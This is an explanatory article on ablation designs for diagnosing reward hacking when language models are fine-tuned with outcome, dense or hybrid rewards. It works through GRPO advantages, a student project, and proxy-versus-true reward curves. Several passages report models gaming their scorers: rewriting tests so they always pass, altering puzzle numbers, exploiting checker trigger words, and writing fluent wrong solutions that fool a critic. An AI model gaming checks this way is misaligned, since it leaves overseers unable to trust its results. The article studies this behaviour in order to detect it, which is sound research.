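# Ablation designs for diagnosing reward hacking in reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models

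## What are sparse, dense and hybrid rewards, and what is reward hacking?

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Many then add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This training raises whatever the score measures, which is rarely exactly what the developers want. Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high score without doing the task properly.

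### The training loop

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes this training as a cycle. The trainer draws a prompt, such as a maths problem. The model samples several responses, called rollouts, and a scoring procedure gives each one a reward. The optimiser then makes the tokens of higher-scoring rollouts more probable and those of lower-scoring ones less probable, and the cycle starts again. Many set-ups also penalise drift from the starting model, measured as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' output probabilities.

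In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model for 10,400 steps, sampling 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions at every step. The reward depended only on correct answers and correct formatting. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The optimiser needs a baseline, because the same reward can be a good result on a hard question and a poor one on an easy question. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, gets its baseline from a second neural network, typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network and compares the rollouts for one prompt with each other. The advantage of rollout i, meaning how much better it did than its group, is

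A_i = (R_i − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

Here R_i is the rollout's reward, and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. The small constant ε keeps the division stable, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual name for training on automatically checkable answers.)

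Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets two answers right. With a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Ignoring ε, each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58. The optimiser applies an answer's advantage to every token in it. If six of the eight were right, the right answers would get +0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73, so the rarer result always gets the advantage of larger magnitude. Dividing by the standard deviation can also make small differences in reward produce advantages as large as those from big differences, which becomes important once the formula includes graded scores.

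If all eight answers are wrong, every reward is 0, so the mean and every advantage are also 0. The reward then contributes nothing to the update, even if some answers were close. The same is true when all eight are right. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore uses a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

How often this happens depends on how likely the model is to succeed before training. Clay and colleagues rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. A 7-billion-parameter model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned the task after a plateau of about 40 steps, while a 1.7-billion-parameter model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. With groups of 16, about 92% of groups would contain no successes at a 0.5% success rate, compared with about 57% at 3.5%. The two models also differ in size, so the starting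 rate may not fully explain the result. But training also failed when the team first fine-tuned a model to produce the quotation nearly 0% of the time.

### One solution, several scores

This research frequently uses two sets of math problems. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, which has 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced MATH, which has 12,500 high-school competition problems rated 1 to 5 for difficulty, and a program can grade the answers by exact match.

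Here is a problem in the style of GSM8K. Ana buys 5 boxes of 12 pens, gives away 18 pens and splits the rest equally among 6 classes. How many pens does each class get? One rollout reads: 5 × 12 = 60; 60 − 18 = 42; 42 ÷ 6 = 8. The first two steps are right, but the last should give 7.

An **outcome reward**, also called a sparse or correctness-only reward, is given once per response and is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. This rollout gets 0. For programming tasks, the code must pass a set of test cases instead.

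A **dense reward** has graded or step-by-step values, so it can distinguish partly successful responses from complete failures. The simplest version here would be the share of correct steps, 2/3. A dense reward doesn't have to be based on steps. For their film quotation, Clay and colleagues also used edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the response into the target.

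A **process reward model** (PRM) is a learned model that scores each reasoning step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) describes a PRM trained on about 800,000 human labels of individual steps to output the probability that each step is correct. Suppose such a model gives our three steps 0.98, 0.96 and 0.10. Averaging these scores gives the solution 0.68, while multiplying them, as in the paper, gives 0.09. The same step scores can therefore produce a very different reward depending on how the designer combines them.

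A **language-model judge** is a general-purpose model instructed to grade responses. It might give this one 7 out of 10. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that such judges have known biases, including a preference for longer answers. A judge can also replace a PRM. In one experiment, Clay and colleagues had a judge award partial credit for each of five intermediate results in a single competition problem.

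A **hybrid reward** combines an outcome reward with a dense one, most simply as a weighted average:

R = λ·R_dense + (1 − λ)·R_outcome

The mixing weight λ is the dense reward's share. With λ = 0.3 and the PRM average as the dense part, the late slip earns 0.3 × 0.68 + 0.7 × 0, or about 0.20. Other hybrids use gating, which counts the dense part only when a condition on correctness holds.

The table sets the late slip beside a bare guess and a correct solution. The PRM and judge scores are made up for illustration.

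| Reward | Late slip (answers 8) | Bare guess (answers 9) | Correct solution (answers 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of correct steps | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
| PRM, average over steps | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Language-model judge | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Hybrid, λ = 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

If a group contained only late slips and bare guesses, the model would learn nothing from the outcome reward, while every other reward in the table would give a higher score to the attempt with sound working. Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently dense and correct reward, unlike a sparse one, can train a model to produce behaviour it almost never showed before.

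Training can also use step scores without averaging them. In the process version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, the trainer normalises all the step scores in a group together, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end. Suppose the step scores in Ana's group average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Our rollout's three steps then normalise to about +1.27, +1.20 and −1.67. Tokens in the first step get the sum of all three, +0.80, and tokens in the last get −1.67. Tokens in the second step get −0.47, even though the step is correct, because the sum includes the mistake in the third. The penalty is concentrated closer to the mistake than it would be under an outcome reward, but it isn't limited to the mistake.

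### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

The **proxy reward** is the score a model trains on. The **true reward** measures what the designers want, and they keep it out of training so that they can use it to judge the result. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) gives a simple example in which some multiple-choice questions come with a hint that points to a particular option. On those questions, the model gets the proxy reward for choosing the hinted option and the true reward for choosing the correct one.

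*Countdown-Code* (2026) uses a more realistic setup. The model has to solve an arithmetic puzzle in one code file, and a second file tests the solution. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward depends on whether the arithmetic is right. Since the model can write to both files, it can change the puzzle's numbers to fit a trivial sum or rewrite the test so it always passes. The paper defines reward hacking as a rollout with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

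Few tasks have a true reward this exact and easy to compute, so researchers otherwise use a better measure than the one in training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one judge model supplies the training score, and a panel of three stronger models regrades the same responses, giving credit only where all three agree. The paper treats the panel as a stronger reference, not as ground truth, which seems right.

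*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, as poor performance on the true reward caused by optimising an imperfect proxy. The definition concerns the whole course of training. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. The paper proves that, if every randomised policy (every way of assigning probabilities to actions) is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only when either it or the true reward is constant, and so useless for training. Almost any proxy is therefore hackable in principle, so the useful question is how much hacking a given training run produces.

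*Correlated Proxies* (2024) points out a gap in the informal definition of reward hacking. If someone trained a model on the true reward with its sign flipped, true performance would fall as the score rose, but nobody would call that reward hacking, because the score was never a sensible proxy. The term implies that the score tracked the goal reasonably well until the model was trained on it.

**Over-optimisation** is training that continues to raise the proxy reward while the true reward falls. The term describes a trend over a run, so a run can contain many hacked rollouts without being over-optimised if its average true reward is still rising.

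The practice of plotting the two rewards against each other goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so the paper used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, and optimised language models against the proxies. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and α and β are fitted constants. A follow-up, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), related the achievable gain to the data used to train the proxy. Once the KL divergence exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons, further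 optimisation risks doing harm.

DeepSeek saw the same pattern in a much larger system. When it trained the system using a learned model of helpfulness, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, fell. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training.

### Do dense rewards leave less room for hacking, or more?

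There is a good argument that scoring each step of a solution reduces reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a check of the final answer gives the same full marks to a rigorous derivation and to a correct guess with invented reasoning attached. A step scorer could distinguish the two. Lightman and colleagues call supervising steps "inherently safer" because it rewards sound reasoning directly, while an outcome reward uses the answer as a stand-in.

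Some argue that dense rewards lead to more hacking because a process reward model (PRM) is a neural network that makes errors of its own. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models can exploit systematic quirks of the scorer without reasoning any better. Yang and colleagues think sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer fewer degrees of freedom, and that each component a designer adds gives the model something new to exploit. DeepSeek writes that a model-based PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

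The disagreement is about whether training finds errors in the answer check or in the step scorer first, and neither side's best-known statement is based on a direct test. Lightman and colleagues used their PRM to pick the best of many finished solutions and deliberately did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote them, so the PRM was never tested against a model that was adapting to it. DeepSeek mentions its own experiments, but for the claim about hacking it cites Gao and colleagues, whose reward models scored whole responses rather than steps.

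A direct test requires an **ablation**, which removes or replaces one component, holds everything else fixed, and attributes any change in the result to that component. Each condition is called an arm. *DeepSeek-R1* includes a small example. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without a reward for the share of words in the target language, which was meant to stop the model from mixing languages in its reasoning. The reward prevented the decline in language consistency that otherwise occurred during training, while mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly. The same design can test step scores by removing them and measuring the true reward in every arm. Each arm requires its own training run, and most published comparisons use models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, code and text-based agent tasks.

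## Which training runs must be compared, and what does each comparison isolate?

A full comparison of outcome, dense and hybrid rewards has six arms, one of which needs no training. Few studies include all six, and the arms a study omits determine which explanations of its result it cannot rule out.

### The six arms

Every other arm starts from the untrained model. Researchers should test it on the same questions as the trained models, with the same prompt, sampling settings and answer parser. Without this baseline, they can rank the rewards but can't show that any of them improved the model. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. The model scored 0.284 before training, 0.413 after training on an outcome reward and 0.447 with the best hybrid, so the outcome reward alone achieved about four-fifths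 of the best hybrid's gain.

Mistakes in measuring this arm can undermine a paper. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models. Most of the papers reported scores for the starting model far below the official or standardised ones, and in several cases the trained model scored lower than the starting model does when evaluated properly. One commenter objected that better evaluation settings might also raise the trained models' scores. Chandak and colleagues agreed that re-testing every model in one set-up would be ideal, but as far as they knew, nobody had released the trained models.

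The outcome-only arm shows what reinforcement learning achieves without feedback on the steps, so it is the baseline for every arm that has such feedback.

The dense-only arm drops the answer check, so nothing else in the reward penalizes a wrong solution that the scorer rates highly. This makes it the strictest test of whether the scorer can serve as an objective by itself. *PRPO* (2026) proposes that training on process scores alone may collapse, and gives a proof that it describes as incomplete.

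Many dense rewards add up several scores, such as one for accuracy and one for appropriate confidence, so another arm removes one of these scores and keeps the rest.

The fixed-weight hybrid keeps the same mixing weight λ throughout training. In the common version that *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes, the dense part is a process reward model's average score.

The gated hybrid counts the dense part of the reward only when the answer is correct. *HaPRL* (2026), which trains an agent to answer questions about images by searching for evidence, multiplies a 0-or-1 answer score by a process score, so a wrong answer gets 0 whatever its process score. The study's outcome-only arm omits the process score, so the two rewards differ only in how they rank correct answers.

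Each comparison tests something different. The trained arms in a comparison must have the same training questions, starting model, number of steps, rollouts per prompt, penalties and tuning effort. The right-hand column lists what is easiest to overlook.

| Comparison | Question it answers | Easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only vs untrained | Did reinforcement learning improve the model? | Prompt, answer parser and length limit at test time |
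| Dense only vs outcome only | Can the dense score replace the answer check? | Cost of scoring the steps; tuning of the outcome arm |
| Dense only vs dense minus a component | What does the component add to the rest of the dense reward? | Relative weights of the remaining components |
| Fixed hybrid vs outcome only | Does step feedback help when the answer check is present? | Penalties that came in along with the dense score |
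| Fixed hybrid vs dense only | Does the answer check prevent a failure of the dense score? | The scorer, its instructions and the same penalties |
| Gated vs fixed hybrid | Does it do harm to reward the steps of wrong answers? | The same λ in both arms |
| Gated hybrid vs outcome only | Does it help to rank correct answers by their reasoning? | Groups in which every answer is correct, which now affect training |

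### What has to be equal

The starting model and the data are the easiest things to match. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) took one partly trained code-repair agent and continued its training in two ways. Both runs used the same overall reward, but one also weighted individual steps by a process score. The run with the process score produced correct repairs 53% of the time, compared with 48% for the other. Because both runs started from the same partly trained agent, the gap can't come from an earlier stage of training. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, also gave the arms of each study the same prompts and evaluation samples under each random seed, so the arms can be compared directly within each seed.

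Training steps are harder to match fairly, because a step can take much more compute in one arm than in another. Singh and colleagues built a dense reward by cutting each solution at five points, sampling four continuations from each cut and measuring the share that reached the right answer. A segment earned credit if it raised that share. These continuations made up 91% of all the tokens the model generated, so the token budget that allowed 584 updates with an outcome reward allowed only 50 with the dense reward.

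Which reward scored higher depended on what the comparison held equal. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the dense reward was 1.5 percentage points ahead of the outcome reward after the same number of updates, but 7.8 points behind after the same training time and 14.3 points behind after the same number of generated tokens.

Singh and colleagues argue for matching compute, which is probably right for choosing a training method. But for diagnosing reward hacking, comparing runs after equal numbers of updates seems more informative, because a model trained for 50 updates on a dense reward has had far less opportunity to exploit it than one trained for 584. A study can report both comparisons from the same runs if it logs accuracy throughout training.

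Logging also matters because the result can depend on when training stops. One of Zhao and colleagues' hybrids added the process term at half the weight of the outcome term throughout training, which corresponds to λ = 1/3. Over training, its process scores kept rising while its outcome scores and task completion fell. After 50 updates, it was behind the outcome-only arm on three of the four task types. Another arm used the same weight until update 20 and then reduced it to zero by update 30. This arm beat the fixed-weight hybrid on all four task types, a difference that would not have appeared if both runs had stopped at update 20.

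The number of rollouts per prompt has to match across arms because larger groups are less likely to be all wrong, so an arm that used them would learn more from the same outcome reward. Length penalties and penalties for drifting from the starting model also have to match, since either can suppress hacking regardless of the rest of the reward.

Papers most easily neglect to match tuning effort, because researchers naturally spend more time on the method they are proposing. Singh and colleagues measured the effect of tuning while testing a different change to training, selecting questions of suitable difficulty. On a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the selection raised accuracy by 1.7 points. Doubling the learning rate of the ordinary outcome-only baseline raised its accuracy by 1.9 points, which put it level with the new method. If the team had kept the baseline's original learning rate, the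 whole gain would have looked like a benefit of selecting questions.

### Why removing a part can give a different answer from adding it

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes several ablation designs. A leave-one-out design removes one part from the full system, an add-one-in design adds parts to the baseline one at a time, and a component swap replaces a part with a simpler or standard alternative. For diagnosing reward hacking, it is also useful to swap in a more accurate scorer, which should reduce a failure if the original scorer's errors caused it.

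Removing a part from the full reward and adding it to the baseline give the same estimate of its effect only if that effect doesn't depend on the other parts. Suppose a reward includes two penalties, either of which is enough to discourage padding. Adding one to the baseline helps, but removing one from the full reward changes nothing because the other still discourages padding. Someone who ran only a leave-one-out study would wrongly conclude that neither matters. The opposite can happen when a scorer has two loopholes and the designers patch both. Adding one patch to the unprotected reward may achieve little, because the model can still learn to exploit the other loophole. Removing either patch from the finished reward then brings back most of the reward hacking.

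Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, ran enough arms to show the difference. They trained models to infer the best explanation of incomplete evidence. Their full reward is the average of three scores:

- correctness, an ordinary outcome reward
- coverage, the share of the observed details that the reasoning accounts for
- direction, which is high when the reasoning moves from the evidence to an explanation and low when it assumes an explanation and works back

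A language-model judge supplies coverage and direction. The table gives the average improvement over the untrained model on 11 held-out tasks, in percentage points.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | +5.91 | +3.77 |
| Correctness and coverage | +6.37 | +4.29 |
| Correctness and direction | +6.26 | +3.93 |
| All three | +8.15 | +7.31 |

On Qwen3-4B, adding coverage to the correctness reward raises performance by only 0.46 points, but removing coverage from the full reward lowers it by 1.89. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the gain is 0.52 points and the loss is 3.38. The direction reward follows the same pattern. Each of the judge's scores would therefore seem barely to matter if we tested only additions, but essential if we tested only removals.

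Salimi and colleagues conclude that coverage and direction complement each other. That may be right, but the total weight on the judge's scores also changes between arms. In the full reward, the judge's two scores together have twice the weight of correctness. When the team dropped one of them, it weighted correctness and the remaining judge score equally, so the judge's share fell from two-thirds to a half. The full reward might therefore do better because it gives the judge more influence. An arm with one-third correctness and two-thirds coverage would help separate the two explanations.

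The four rows form a small factorial design, which tests every combination of the parts under study. The methods guide recommends such designs because changing one factor at a time can't detect interactions. However, each optional part doubles the number of arms, so two parts need four arms and three need eight, and each arm needs its own training runs.

When a full factorial would take too much compute, researchers can at least add each component to the baseline separately and remove each from the full system separately. *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020) did this for Rainbow, a game-playing agent that combines several improvements to an earlier agent, DQN, and averaged 10 runs per condition. Combining all the improvements gave the best agent overall, but the value of each varied between games, and removing one of them sometimes improved performance.

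Leave-one-out designs remain common in work on process rewards. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removed a safeguard that stops step scores from systematically favouring wrong answers, and kept the scorer and all other settings unchanged. The average response to 2025 AIME problems grew from about 1,157 to 1,274 tokens. The study measured length as well as accuracy, and this increase is a clue to what the model learned to do without the safeguard.

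*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), which trains a model to judge responses, reports an average score of 0.648 for its full reward. The score falls to 0.616 without the process reward, and to 0.628 if the process reward also counts when the model's verdict is wrong. These two ablations address two of the questions in the table of comparisons, because the first is close to an outcome-only arm and the second is an ungated hybrid.

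### A worked example from a student project

*Dense Language Rewards for Reasoning*, by Diya Kejriwal, Gurmeher Kaur and Andrew Su, covers five of the six arms in one small study. It is a student final project from CS224R, Stanford's deep reinforcement learning course. Its results are too limited to settle much, but the design is unusually easy to follow.

The students trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with GRPO and two rollouts per question. To save memory they used QLoRA, which compresses the original model and trains a small set of added parameters. For the dense reward, a program extracted the last five steps of each solution and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, acted as the critic. It gave each step t two scores:

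- a correctness score c_t of 0, 0.5 or 1, for how far the step helps towards a correct solution
- a calibration score k_t of −0.2, 0 or 0.1, which rewards justified confidence and penalises confident mistakes

The last step has a weight w_t of 2 and every other step has a weight of 1. The five rewards are:

R_outcome = 1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0

R_dense = Σ w_t (c_t + k_t) / Σ w_t

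R_dense without calibration = Σ w_t c_t / Σ w_t

R_hybrid = 0.5 · R_dense + 0.5 · R_outcome

R_gated = 0.5 · R_dense · [1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0] + 0.5 · R_outcome

The earlier solution about Ana's pens, which is wrong only in the last of its three steps, shows how they differ. Suppose the critic gives each correct step a correctness score of 1 and a calibration score of 0.1. If it detects the mistake, it gives the last step 0 and −0.2, so the dense reward is (1.1 + 1.1 − 0.4) / 4 = 0.45. If it misses the mistake, it gives the last step 1 and 0.1 too, and the dense reward is 1.1.

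| Reward | Wrong answer, critic notices | Wrong answer, critic misses it | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dense | 0.45 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Dense without calibration | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hybrid | 0.23 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Gated hybrid | 0 | 0 | 1.05 |

Under the dense reward, a wrong answer that fools the critic earns as much as a correct one. It earns about half as much under the hybrid reward and nothing under the gated hybrid. If the model learns to fool the critic, the dense arm should therefore be affected most and the gated arm least.

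The students tested the models on held-out problems from GSM8K and from the two hardest levels of MATH. A dash marks an arm they didn't run.

| Arm | GSM8K | MATH levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – |
| Outcome only | 74% | 52% |
| Dense only | 65% | – |
| Dense without calibration | 58% | – |
| Fixed-weight hybrid | 81% | 50% |
| Gated hybrid | – | 59% |

The students call the dense reward without calibration a "correctness-only ablation", which can mislead readers. This reward scores the correctness of the steps, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, and never checks the final answer. Salimi and colleagues use "correctness-only" for the opposite design, in which the reward depends on the final answer and ignores the steps. A reader who confused the two meanings would think the sparse reward came last on GSM8K with 58%, when it scored 74%, second only to the hybrid.

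### What the contrasts suggest, and where the design leaks

On GSM8K, replacing the answer check with the critic's scores lowered accuracy by 9 points, while combining the two in a plain hybrid raised it 7 points above the answer check alone. On the harder MATH problems, the plain hybrid had no advantage, but the gated version scored 9 points higher than the plain hybrid. These results fit the explanation that the critic's feedback is useful but exploitable, and that tying it to the correct answer limits the harm. GSM8K accuracy was measured on only about 100 test questions, so chance could explain some of the gaps.

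The students' main evidence of reward hacking is that the dense arm had higher training rewards than the outcome arm but lower accuracy. The two rewards use different scales, which weakens this comparison. In the pens example, the wrong solution gets 0.45 from a critic that detects the mistake and 0 from the answer check, so a dense arm can show a higher average reward without any exploitation. A rising dense reward and falling accuracy within the same run would be better evidence. The students also read samples of the output and found long, fluent solutions with wrong answers and high critic scores. These samples support their interpretation more directly, but the students don't report how common such solutions were.

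The calibration result also has more than one possible explanation. Accuracy fell by a further 7 points when the students removed the calibration score, which they had suspected of rewarding fluent mistakes. They conclude that calibration carries useful information. It may also have helped by breaking ties. Without it, two solutions whose steps all look correct get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from a tied pair.

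The length penalty is a more serious problem. The methods section describes a 0.3 deduction for responses longer than 900 words, but only for the hybrid reward. If the other arms had no such penalty, the hybrid differs from the dense-only arm in two ways. Since the students describe the hacked solutions as long, the penalty might have discouraged them even without the answer check. It is also unclear whether the gated hybrid kept the penalty, which leaves some doubt about the comparison between the two hybrids.

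Some of the students' conclusions depend on arms they never trained. They write that hacking becomes more severe on harder problems, but they didn't train the dense-only arm on MATH. They also suggest that harder problems in particular require gating, but without a gated arm on GSM8K, they can't know whether gating would have helped there too.

The most serious omission may be the lack of an untrained arm. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives a GSM8K score of 91.6% for the same starting model, more than 10 points above the best trained arm. The evaluation settings probably differ, and the students used a much smaller set of questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, all four rewards could have made the model worse, with the hybrid doing the least harm. A strict answer parser or a short response limit could also have lowered every score, in which case some of the differences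 between arms might reflect formatting rather than mathematical ability.

Finally, the runs lasted only about 100 to 200 steps. With more training, the hybrid might have declined, as Zhao and colleagues' fixed-weight arm did, or the outcome-only arm might have caught up.

Most of these gaps would take little work to close. Three more training runs would complete the grid: the gated hybrid on GSM8K, and the dense reward with and without calibration on MATH. The untrained model only has to be evaluated on each benchmark. The length penalty would take more work because it has to apply to every arm or to none, and any arm that used a different rule would have to be rerun.

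## How can over-optimisation be told apart from other training failures?

Low accuracy after training doesn't show what went wrong. The model may have learned to exploit the score, but it may also have learned nothing, learned from a noisy score or memorised its training questions. Researchers can separate these cases by tracking the proxy reward and the true reward on the same rollouts throughout a single run.

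### Two rewards for the same rollouts

At every step, the trainer records each rollout's true reward alongside the proxy reward that drives the update. Over-optimisation appears as a rising proxy reward and a falling true reward. Both rewards come from the same rollouts, so a gap between them can't be due to differences in questions, sampling settings or model version.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions. Their proxy reward counted case citations, legal jargon and total words, and ignored the answer. Over 476 steps, the average proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to +1.7. The true reward, which was +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, stayed near zero. Accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell from 50% to 7%, mostly because the share of responses with an answer in the required format fell from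 90% to 11%.

A badly chosen true reward can hide a failure like this. Before training, the model got 50% of the held-out questions right and 40% wrong, for an average true reward of about +0.10. Afterwards it got 7% right and 4% wrong, for an average of about +0.03. Accuracy fell by 43 points, but the true reward fell by only about 0.07 because guessing and not answering earn nearly the same. Plotting accuracy and the share of answered questions separately would be safer.

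Sahoo and Shenk also summarise the divergence in a single number, the regret gap:

regret gap = gain in proxy reward − α × gain in true reward

The constant α converts true-reward units into proxy units. The gap ended at about 1.1, which is the proxy reward the model had gained without a matching gain in true reward. Estimating α requires assuming that the two rewards move together during the first tenth of training. But accuracy on a smaller held-out set had already fallen from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, so the assumption probably fails and the exact size of the gap means little. Comparing the two reward curves does not require this assumption.

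Exploitation doesn't always make the true reward fall. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models against learned reward models and found that 41% to 66% of the proxy gain was not matched by a gain in a separate gold reward, which levelled off. In *Countdown-Code*, the true reward levelled off in two models when they began to cheat and dropped in two others. A flat true reward while the proxy rises is therefore a good reason to read the outputs, even though it isn't over-optimisation in the strict sense.

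### Why the training rewards of different arms can't be compared

Each reward function has its own scale, so one arm can receive a higher reward than another for the same work, as in the student project.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The scores are wrong, but GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so the constant cancels and training proceeds exactly as it would with the true reward. A single measurement of the gap between the proxy and the true reward therefore shows very little, and how the gap changes during training is the useful evidence. To compare arms, researchers need to measure the same true reward on the same held-out questions.

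### What each failure looks like

| Failure | Proxy reward | True reward, same rollouts | True reward, new questions | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimisation | Rises | Falls, sometimes after rising | Falls | Read rollouts with a high proxy and low true reward |
| No learning signal | Flat | Flat | Flat | Count groups in which all rollouts score the same |
| Noisy reward | Rises slowly or not very far | Rises slowly or not very far; may fall if noise is heavy | Same | Rescore a sample with a more accurate scorer |
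| Ordinary overfitting | Rises | Rises | Levels off or falls | Compare training questions with new ones |
| Unstable optimisation | Falls or swings | Falls or swings | Falls or swings | Repeat with smaller or clipped updates |

A flat reward can have a trivial cause. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run on arithmetic puzzles in which a 256-token limit cut off every response. All of them failed the check, so every group had identical rewards, and no change to the reward function would have fixed the run. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of responses were cut off and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3.

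Noise usually weakens learning without reversing it. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short Python programs, and inverted all the test results for a group of rollouts with probability p. Inverting the results flips the sign of every advantage A, so the average advantage becomes

(1 − p)·A − p·A = (1 − 2p)·A

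At 20% noise, the average push is 60% as strong as without noise but still in the right direction. When the team tested the trained models with error-free tests, average scores were within about 1 percentage point of clean training at noise rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. Scores dropped substantially at noise rates of 40% and above. The 95% confidence interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss may be somewhat larger than the measured difference.

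Checker errors that depend on what the model writes are more dangerous than random ones, because the model can learn to trigger them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on decimal arithmetic and logged both the checker's reward and the true reward. Random errors only delayed learning. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the true reward levelled off too early. When the trigger word was "python", the true reward fell to nearly zero because the models began to write imitation Python code with made-up output.

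The checker's initial error rate didn't predict which of these would happen. In another test, Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept wrong answers that were close to the right one. Accepting them only above or only below the right answer did more harm than accepting them on both sides, even though the one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start. This is probably because it steadily pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate.

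In overfitting, unlike over-optimisation, the proxy may be perfectly accurate on the training questions. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH for 20 passes through the data. After the fifth pass, success on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, while accuracy on new problems stayed at about 72%. *RLoop* (2025) attributes a similar divergence to forgetting, since the model kept learning to solve additional problems but lost the ability to solve others. Because overfitting and forgetting can both produce a rising training reward with flat test accuracy, diagnosing reward hacking also requires measuring the true reward on the training questions.

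### An experiment with an exact true reward

Most studies have to approximate the true reward, but *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can compute it exactly. The model sees an access-control policy, a request by an AI agent to use a tool, and the decision to allow or block the request, then explains the decision in two to four sentences. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the destination of the data. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out which features determined each decision.

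The true reward depends on minimal sufficient reasons. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of features that guarantees the decision whatever the values of the other features, but would not if any feature in the set were removed. Precision P is the share of features cited in the explanation that belong to at least one such reason. Recall R is the largest share of any single reason's features that the explanation cites. The reward is 2PR / (P + R), with deductions if the explanation is too long or states the wrong decision.

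Suppose a simplified policy has ten yes-or-no features and blocks a request only if the user is unauthenticated and the destination is public. The table scores four explanations of a blocked request, all of which correctly say that the policy blocked it. The sufficiency proxy holds the cited features fixed, varies all the others and measures how often the decision stays the same.

| Features cited | True reward | Sufficiency proxy | Outcome only |
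|---|---|---|---|
| Both relevant features | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One relevant feature | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1 |
| All ten features | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Two irrelevant features | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

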